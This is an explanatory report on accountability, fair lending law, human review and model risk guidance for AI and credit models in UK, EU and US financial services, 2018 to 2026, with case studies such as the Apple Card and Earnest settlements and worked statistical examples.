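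They were probably right. An executive for AI would know little about whether a lender's cut-off was sensible or an insurer was handling claims fairly, and the heads of those businesses might ask fewer questions if somebody else were answerable. But under this approach, nobody may see the risks across the whole firm. If the lending, claims and fraud departments all buy systems built on the same vendor's model, each will judge only its own use, and a fault in the model will affect all three.

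Demand for guidance continued into January 2026, when the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to cover accountability and the level of assurance senior managers should have about AI that might harm customers. The MPs had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque systems, and concluded that the regulators were not doing enough.

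The regulators replied in April. The Bank of England denied taking a "wait and see" approach, and the FCA pointed to a 2024 update on how its existing rules apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, credited the Bank with "grasping the nettle to some extent", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*.

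In July, Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, reported to its board on how AI might change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) proposed no changes to the Senior Managers Regime. The firms and others he consulted had asked for clarity about how to apply the current system rather than for a different one, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

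Mills describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the person's role. An "operator" uses AI as a tool, and a "collaborator" plans and acts with it. At the "consultant" level, AI recommends and a person decides. An "approver" authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an "observer" only monitors results while the system acts within agreed limits. Mills expects the regime to come under strain towards the observer end of this scale. But ordinary loan software that refuses applicants by itself already works at the observer level, and lenders have long had to supervise decisions that no person makes case by case.

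A newer problem is that the person in charge may be unable to find out why the system did something, or may not know that it has changed. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), Mills warns that without guidance, opacity and drift could make it harder for the FCA to identify who was in fact responsible, and for senior managers to show that they had meaningful control. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that he suggests clearer guidance on reasonable steps, supported by tools for testing and monitoring AI.

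The FCA's main contribution since then is the set of examples of good and poor practice that it published in October. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out an ambition, shared with the regulators, to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability "robust".

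### When the tool fails and the manager did not

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives an example of why managers want more guidance. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons nobody can yet fix. The manager's company adds imperfect safeguards. Customers now get a decision in two days instead of a month, and in 95% of cases they get the same decision as before. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers the matter open to dispute.

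A manager's accountability should depend largely on what happened after the launch. Suppose a tool would seriously harm 500 customers over 10,000 cases. A manager who had staff check a random sample of 200 cases in the first week would expect to find about ten failures, with a less than 1 in 25,000 chance of finding none. She could then have restricted the tool before it reached most of those customers. A manager who knew about the risk and arranged no checks would be in a much weaker position, even if the pilot had gone equally well. Guidance could include this without discussing the technology.

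The anthropologist Madeleine Elish makes a more fundamental criticism. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. That person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, people focused on the operators' mistakes rather than on the design of the systems they were trying to control.

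Abarca does not fit Elish's description well. He had a budget, a staff and a seat on the executive committee, and he had already helped delay the migration once. He was under pressure because his bank's owner wanted the move and the supplier belonged to the same group, but he could have asked for better evidence. A loan officer who has two minutes to approve each of the software's recommendations fits the description much better. The regime reduces the risk that a firm will blame that officer, because it makes executives answerable.

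The risk for executives is greatest when a firm makes someone responsible for a system without giving them power over it. Suppose a foreign parent company chooses an AI vendor for the whole group and refuses to let its British subsidiary test the model or switch it off. The subsidiary's head of lending would still be answerable for the model. The burden of proof gives her some protection, because the regulator has to show what she could reasonably have done. Her best protection is to object in writing before the launch and refuse the responsibility if the firm ignores her objection.

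### Few cases and little evidence

Supporters of the regime argue that people ask harder questions when they know they will be held personally accountable. Critics reply that senior managers seldom are. In 2024 the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. It was only the third successful case against a senior manager under the conduct rules in eight years, and the second about reasonable steps, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* concludes that managers should divide responsibilities clearly and be cautious about taking several senior roles at once.

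Such fines are unlikely to deter anyone by themselves. Suppose a manager earns £600,000, would face a fine of 15% of that, and has a 1 in 50 chance of being fined if her area fails. Even if failure is certain, the expected cost of the fine is £1,800, and a bonus for launching on time could easily be worth more. But she may also fear the long wait for a decision and the damage to her reputation. Abarca waited five years between the failure and the penalty, and a public finding of this kind can end a career. So the small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable person would have done.

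Most of the evidence on whether the regime changes conduct is opinion. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) concluded that senior managers in banks had become clear about what accountability meant for them, and that many had taken stronger ownership of their areas. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, agreed, and its *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime* mentions better conversations about culture. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (April 2026) described the regime as "widely regarded" as having made firms safer. The FCA and PRA run the regime, UK Finance represents firms subject to it, and none of these judgements compares what managers did with what they would have done without it.

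Banks joined the regime in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other firms in 2019, so researchers could test its effect better by looking for changes after those dates, such as fewer serious system failures or more postponed launches. It would still be hard to separate the regime's effect from that of the many other rules that changed after the financial crisis. TSB's migration took place entirely under the regime, with a clear map of responsibilities, and still failed. That one failure proves little, however, because launches that worried managers quietly delayed do not make the news.

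Some evidence suggests that the regime affects decisions about AI. In June 2025 the FCA and the UK's data protection regulator reported that firms were worried about who would be responsible when a vendor's AI made automated decisions about customers. According to Ropes & Gray, uncertainty under the regime had led some firms to hold back from using these tools. The regime is working as its supporters hoped if a manager rejects a system because the vendor won't let her test it. But she might also reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than her staff because she is less likely to be blamed for her staff's mistakes, which would protect her at her customers' expense.

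## Refused loans, 2018 to 2026: explanations, discrimination tests and human review

A refused applicant seldom knows which manager is responsible for the lender's software, but she can ask why the lender turned her down. To answer truthfully, the lender has to find out which version of the model scored her, what data it used and which rule or cut-off led to the refusal. If she suspects discrimination, the lender also has to show how it treated similar applicants and what tests it ran. One complaint can therefore force a lender to reconstruct how it approved and validated the model.

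### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted against her, and it isn't enough to say that she didn't reach the minimum score.

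A model may use dozens of variables, so a lender that refuses an applicant has to pick out the ones that counted most against her. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed. Suppose a lender awards points for each variable, and the applicant gets 20 for her payment history, 30 for the length of her credit history and 35 for her income. Applicants who barely passed average 45, 40 and 30. Payment history is then the main reason for refusing her, length of credit history is the second, and income is not a reason. The lender may instead compare her with the average of all applicants, which can change the order, so two lenders with the same model could truthfully give her different reasons. A neural network has no fixed points for each variable, so the lender needs a second method to estimate what each one contributed, and someone has to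 validate that method too.

Accurate reasons help applicants catch bad data. If a credit bureau has put a stranger's missed payment on an applicant's file, a refusal letter that cites missed payments helps her find the error. The lender must also name the bureau, and she can get a free copy of the file and dispute the entry. But the letter would not reveal a mistyped approval cut-off, because the lender would still list her weakest variables.

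### What remains of federal fair lending law

The Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a lender intentionally treats people differently, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral policy puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough business reason. Giving women lower credit limits because they are women is disparate treatment. Disparate impact is usually the greater concern with models, because a developer can leave out race and still include a variable closely linked to it.

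The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April, removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the rule as one of several steps by the Trump administration to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement.

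The rule changes how the agency interprets the Act but does not amend the Act. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a critical summary by consumer lawyers, pointedly says that the rule "asserts" that the Act does not cover disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's note, says it is unclear whether courts will agree.

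As of December 2026, federal law still bans intentional discrimination and requires specific reasons for a refusal. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it survived the CFPB's withdrawal of 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover disparate impact, and states can enforce their own laws. A lender that stopped testing for disparate impact because of the April rule would take a considerable risk.

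### An approval ratio of 0.75

The simplest test for discrimination compares approval rates between groups. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B, the ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75. Analysts usually look more closely when the ratio is below 0.8, a threshold that comes from American employment guidelines of 1978 and is not a limit in any lending law.

A ratio of 0.75 does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that legitimately matter to a lender. In this invented example, the lender divides applicants by credit history and treats the groups identically within each category.

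| Credit history | Group A: approved / applied | Group B: approved / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 640 / 800 (80%) | 400 / 500 (80%) |
| Weak | 80 / 400 (20%) | 140 / 700 (20%) |
| All | 720 / 1,200 (60%) | 540 / 1,200 (45%) |

The whole difference comes from the larger share of group B with weak credit histories. That may settle the question of disparate treatment, but an analyst looking for disparate impact also has to ask whether the lender's measure of credit history predicts default, whether it does so equally well for both groups, and whether the lender could use another measure that predicts just as well and refuses fewer people in group B. To answer these questions, the analyst needs the validation report and a record of the alternatives the model's developers tried.

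A lender can also pass the test and still discriminate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,200 applicants in group B have strong histories, but the lender approves only 65% of them and 10% of the 200 with weak histories. It approves 670 people in group B, or 56%, so the ratio is 0.93 and the lender passes easily, even though it approves applicants in group B less often than applicants in group A with similar histories, whether strong or weak. The ratio is also of little use when a lender approves almost everyone. Approval rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, but applicants in the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

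Sample size also matters. If each group has only 20 applicants, approvals of 12 and 9 give the same ratio of 0.75, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about four times in ten. With 1,200 applicants in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for that ratio.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, Apple Card, in August 2019, with Goldman making the lending decisions. In November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's founders reported something similar. Within days Goldman reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

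The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial supervisor, investigated. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, made between the card's launch and the first complaints. A regression makes roughly the same comparison as the table above, but with many variables at once. It estimates how much being a woman changes the outcome when factors such as credit score, income and debts are the same. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no unlawful discrimination of either kind.

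The supervisor also asked Goldman to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as missed payments or the amount of existing debt, and these appeared consistent with its credit policy. Couples who thought of their finances as shared often had quite different credit records, for example because only one partner was named on the mortgage. Goldman also had a programme for checking that its policy and model did not use prohibited characteristics or produce disparate impacts.

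The bank could defend itself because it had complete data about its applicants, could retrieve the reasons for individual decisions, and had fair lending checks in place before anyone complained. It did much worse at telling customers what it knew. The department criticised its customer service and transparency, especially a rule that made new cardholders wait six months to appeal against their credit limit. Goldman dropped the rule after the publicity. American law required an explanation only for a refusal, so a customer with a surprisingly low limit had no right to one.

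The finding is strong evidence that Goldman did not treat similar women and men differently, but it depends on how the analysis defines "similar". If a couple put the mortgage in the husband's name, only his credit record benefits, and adjusting for credit records means treating the resulting gap as legitimate. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality in this way. The department published its conclusion without the detailed regression results, so outsiders cannot check how sensitive the finding is to the choice of variables.

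### Earnest's missing tests

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) concerns a lender with far weaker records, if the state's allegations are right. Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, while denying that it had broken the law.

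The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC* describes how Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate at an applicant's college until September 2017. A borrower who had never missed a payment could lose points because other former students had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until June 2023, the company also automatically refused non-citizens without at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay.

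Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. Until 2018, however, individual underwriters could override both decisions and prices, and Earnest had no set practice for recording why, which made the decisions harder to reconstruct. The state alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different results, and that Earnest designed a later model partly to replicate these human decisions. If so, that model could have fit its training data accurately and still repeated the underwriters' arbitrary choices.

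Another policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy. The officer never received a certificate, so an examiner who had read only the policy would have wrongly thought the control was in use.

The state said the refusal letters were also unreliable. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational variables, even when these had lowered the applicant's score. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Later, a model generated the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee who could not see how the lending model had reached its result then had to work out why it had refused the applicant.

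Earnest must now test its lending models every year and after events such as an update. Its inventory must include each model's training data, parameters, test results and dates of use. For every application, it must keep a record of the inputs, the prediction and its use, the decision, any price and, later, the loan's repayment history. It must document lending decisions, including those made by people, and keep the documents for four years. It must also be able to validate every reason it gives in a refusal letter. With these records, Earnest could reconstruct a decision much as Goldman did.

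The two cases are hard to compare directly because New York examined data and reported finding no violation, whereas Massachusetts never had to prove its allegations. A company may also settle because litigation would cost more. Still, Massachusetts could build a case largely on missing tests, certificates and reasons for overrides. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as an example of states stepping in after federal enforcement declined. Massachusetts relied partly on the federal Act, so the CFPB's new reading would weaken some of the state's claims today. But the state also invoked its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB cannot change.

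Lenders may also have to defend decisions years after making them. Earnest stopped using the college default rate nearly eight years before the settlement. Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months, but an applicant has five years to sue under the Act. A lender that deletes everything after 25 months complies with the rule but may no longer have the evidence it needs to defend itself.

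### Two European rulings on credit scores

Loan applicants in the European Union can challenge a refusal through data protection law. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

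In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court rejected the argument that the rules on automated decisions did not concern credit bureaus because they only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. In this case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

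Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. This matters because bureaus can get scores wrong, as Equifax did in 2022. The ruling still allows credit scoring, and it does not cover a lender that treats the score as one piece of evidence among several. But a lender that nearly always refuses people with low scores will find it hard to claim that its staff make the decision.

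In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because few people could use either to check the result. The Court suggested that a firm might instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome.

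The lender could write to the applicant whose file contained a stranger's missed payment: "We estimated a 13% risk of default. Without the missed payment on your file, our estimate would have been 6%, and we approve loans below 10%." She would then know to dispute the missed payment. To write this, the lender needs the exact inputs and model version used in her assessment. If a firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it can't simply refuse to disclose it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's.

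A new EU consumer credit directive is due to apply from 20 November 2026. For the loans it covers, consumers will be able to ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision.

### The AI Act and the new British rules

The EU's AI Act will add duties for firms that supply or use credit scoring systems. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when firms use it to detect fraud. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the EU formally agreed in June to postpone them. The amending law, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets 2 December 2027 as the new date.

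artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by being able to disregard its output and halt it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also tell applicants that it is using the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the lender has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

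The lender must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires, possibly for much longer. Six months would be too short for many disputes, since an applicant may not discover an error on her file until another lender refuses her a year later.

A scoring system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. This gives lenders some incentive to leave old models unchanged, and they will probably argue that retraining on newer data is not a significant design change.

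The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, when the relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, a firm has no longer needed one of the GDPR's three exceptions to make a significant decision without human involvement. It can rely on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but do not have to follow them.

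British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal isn't meaningfully involved, but it is much harder to say what involvement would be enough.

### How professionals used a machine's advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in a large experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first asked 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. In the lending version, each received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to repay. In the hiring version, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could.

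The researchers trained two models to predict the results. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. Then 1,411 professionals, half in banking and half in human resources, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic model. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

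Participants rarely deferred to the model. Even when its advice strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Bankers without advice earned back an average of 109 units for every 100 lent. Those with the generic model earned 110 and would have earned 120 by always following it. Those with the fair model earned 107 and would have earned 115.

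The advice still affected whom they chose. The generic model shifted choices against Italians, so having a person make the final decision did not filter out its bias. The results on gender are less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that people choosing alone favoured women, that the fair model removed this bias and that the generic model reversed it. In the full report's detailed results, both models reduced the bias against men, and there was a clear reversal only among male participants. The nationality result is therefore safer to rely on.

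Participants also misjudged their own behaviour, as those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. A lender therefore cannot rely on its reviewers' own accounts to find out whether they exercise independent judgement, but it can count how often they overrule the software and compare the results.

The experiment has important limits. Repaying money in a game is not much like repaying a loan, and bankers earned only €4.40 on average. They chose between two people, whereas a reviewer usually decides whether one refusal should stand. The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the 120 and 115 units may overstate how good the advice was. Most importantly, participants saw only the characteristics the model used and could not read a bank statement or telephone the applicant, so they had little chance to find relevant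 information that the model lacked.

### Evidence that people can catch errors

Reviewers can be useful when they have more information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied American child welfare workers who used a risk score to decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they could read the allegations and the family's records.

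This evidence is better than the Joint Research Centre's game in that it comes from real decisions with serious consequences. However, it comes from a different field and from trained staff who handled such reports every day. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied lending, also considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The two sets of findings are compatible if people help most when they have information that the model lacks, and help little or do harm when they only reconsider the same few facts.

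Reviewing every refusal is therefore a poor use of reviewers' time. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 2% of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. She approves 160 people who should have had a loan and 490 who should not. Suppose instead that she reviews only 1,000 refusals that applicants have challenged with some evidence, and that 20% of these are wrong. She still approves 160 people who should have had a loan, but only 40 who should not. In 333 hours, she could spend 20 minutes on each of these 1,000 cases, compared with two minutes each if she reviewed all 10,000.

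Some people who are wrongly refused may never complain, so a lender that relies on complaints to find mistakes also needs to check a random sample of its other refusals and look for patterns that no single applicant could see.

### What a reviewer needs to stop a bad decision

Any of four faults could have led to the refusal of a sound £8,000 loan, and a reviewer needs very different information and authority to deal with each one.

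| Fault | What the reviewer needs to see | What she needs the right to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The credit file and the applicant's own evidence | Correct the entry and score the application again |
| Bad model | How other self-employed applicants fared, and the model's known weaknesses | Approve the loan, and send the model back to the validators |
| Wrong cut-off | The cut-off that the credit committee approved | Have automatic refusals suspended |
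| Use outside the approved purpose | The model's entry in the inventory | Have the model withdrawn from these loans |

Many reviewers would have enough information to find only the first. They see one application at a time, so a mistyped cut-off of 5% looks to them like the bank's policy. Giving them the committee's decision and a summary of the validation report would take very little effort.

Giving reviewers authority is more difficult, because Dupont and colleagues observed a reluctance to contradict algorithms. In interviews after the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. The professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and worried that nobody told them how their decisions turned out. If a lender criticises reviewers for approving loans that default but never for upholding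 mistaken refusals, the reviewers will learn to agree with the software. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the combined results of people and AI.

A lender also needs to prove that its oversight is real. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says an organisational chart does not prove this. It calls for a named reviewer, what she can decide, what should prompt her to intervene, whom she escalates problems to, and a record of what happened when the system malfunctioned. Such records also protect applicants from arbitrary decisions by the reviewer. Earnest's underwriters had wide freedom to overrule the model, and the state objected that they used it inconsistently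 and did not record their reasons.

The override rate, the share of the model's decisions that reviewers reverse, is a useful warning sign but can be ambiguous. A reviewer who upholds all 1,000 refusals she sees may have an excellent model or may not be reading the files. The lender can check by including a few test cases with deliberate errors, such as an income that is obviously monthly but recorded as yearly. If 20 of the cases contain such errors and she catches only two, her approval of the other 980 is very little evidence that those refusals were correct.

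A reviewer can usually overturn only individual decisions. If she reverses ten refusals of self-employed applicants in a week, she has probably found a fault in the model. She then needs the authority to suspend automatic refusals for that group, or quick access to someone who has it.

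## New model rules and AI agents, 2023 to 2026: how much proof supervisors now ask for

A reviewer who finds a fault in a lending model can get it suspended only if, before launch, the bank tested the model properly and gave someone the power to stop it. Supervisors disagree about how much of this preparation a bank should have to prove. The UK, Canada and the United States have all rewritten their guidance on model risk since 2023. The British and Canadian guidance now covers more kinds of model, while the American agencies have narrowed theirs and left out AI agents and generative AI.

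### Three countries' guidance on models

The PRA published its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to British banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A small lender without that permission is outside its scope, even if software makes all its lending decisions.

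In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies of every size, though firms may control low-risk models less strictly.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued their new guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Fewer than 100 of the country's roughly 4,000 banks are that large, but those banks hold most of the industry's assets. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business that community banks traditionally avoid.

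| | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 | US: SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those with permission to use their own capital models | All federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies | Mainly banks above $30 billion |
| AI | Included if it meets a broad definition of a model | Included by name | Included, except for generative AI and agents |
| Who approves | The board approves the framework, a senior manager answers for it, and a designated person or body approves each model | A designated approver, who considers the reviewer's findings | The bank decides, but should make responsibilities clear |
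| When validation happens | Before use, with any exception escalated | Before use, in proportion to the risk | Generally before first use, but later in urgent cases, with added controls |
| Records | An inventory, documentation and a regular self-assessment | An inventory with a minimum content, and documentation | Enough information to understand the risks |
| If a firm falls short | The PRA can demand improvements, and can impose penalties if the firm has also broken a binding rule | OSFI can demand improvements, and can issue a binding direction over unsafe practices | No criticism for departing from the guidance, but possible action over unsafe practices or breaches of law |

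None of these documents is a law. A British or Canadian firm that ignores its supervisor's guidance should still expect the supervisor to ask why, whereas the American agencies have told banks that departing from their guidance is not in itself a problem.

SS1/23 also requires whoever approves a model to make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. This duty might have helped at JPMorgan in 2012, where nobody checked that the Chief Investment Office had automated its model. The American agencies say that documentation can help a bank track recommendations, but they do not make anyone responsible for carrying them out.

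Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed separate guidelines for AI in November 2025. They would apply to all the financial firms it supervises and cover generative AI and agents. According to the FSB, a group of firms convened by the central bank produced a toolkit on AI risk in March 2026.

### What the American agencies changed

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

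This changes the legal position less than it seems to, because regulations from 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, though they could cite guidance as an example of safe practice. An examiner can still criticise a bank for letting an untested model decide $2 billion of lending, but she has to show why that was unsafe and cannot write that the bank failed to follow SR 26-2.

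The definition of a model has narrowed to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This is mostly sensible, since a bank gains little from validating simple calculations. But the most striking error in JPMorgan's model was a wrong divisor in a spreadsheet. The model as a whole would still be covered because it rested on statistical theory, but a bank that dismissed its individual spreadsheets as arithmetic could easily repeat the mistake. The PRA, by contrast, asks banks to consider applying relevant controls to complex rules that matter to their decisions, even when those rules are not models.

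The agencies want a bank to put most effort into its most material models. Materiality depends on a model's exposure (how much business its output affects) and its purpose. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement is more material than one that forecasts demand for stationery. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

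Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review", not on how the bank organises its risk management, so a bank does not need a separate validation department. It still needs effective challenge, which the agencies define much as they did in 2011. They also warn that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives. A validator may work alongside the developers if she is objective and can get the model changed.

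### Using a model before anyone has validated it

A bank should generally validate a model before its first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may prevent this. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

Suppose a sudden recession makes a bank's credit model useless. A replacement is ready, but validation will take eight weeks. The bank makes 2,000 loans of $8,000 a week, so it would lend $128 million before the validators finish. If the new model has a flaw that adds five percentage points to the default rate, and the bank loses 80% of each loan that defaults, the flaw costs about $5.1 million. If the bank lets the model decide only a tenth of the loans and has experienced staff decide the rest, the flaw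 costs about $500,000. The bank can set this limit without knowing what the flaw is.

The 2011 guidance suggested a deadline for finishing the validation, but the 2026 guidance doesn't mention one. A bank would be wise to set one anyway, because once a model is in use and seems to work, the business has what it wanted and the validators tend to move on to something more urgent.

### Agents outside the guidance

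The Federal Reserve and the other agencies excluded generative AI and agents from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank should still use its own risk management and governance to decide how to control any tool the guidance does not cover. Other AI, such as a neural network that estimates defaults, remains in scope.

This division is awkward when one decision uses both kinds of software. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's income from her payslips, and a logistic regression uses that figure to estimate her risk. The guidance covers the regression but not the language model, although misreading her income would harm her as much as a bad weight in the regression. A careful validator would treat the language model's output as input data and check it against payslips that staff have read themselves.

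The agencies promised a request for information on AI. It would collect comments from banks and the public, but would not by itself give banks guidance on controlling AI agents.

### The argument for a lighter approach

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, is the most prominent advocate of a lighter approach. In a speech on 7 July 2026, she argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She is well placed to do this because she also chairs the FSB committee that oversees its work on AI. In a letter to her that July, the GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and other market firms, welcomed the FSB's draft and asked for advice that stays proportionate and based on principles.

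Validators' time is scarce, so banks have good reason to be selective about which models get a full validation. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and each full validation takes one person six weeks. Validating them all every year would take about 133 people working 45 weeks each. If 700 of the models are immaterial and need only a day each, the bank needs about 43 people, or it can keep more validators and examine the other 300 models much more thoroughly. Delay also has drawbacks. The FSB notes that a firm that doesn't adopt AI may be less able to control some risks, such as fraud.

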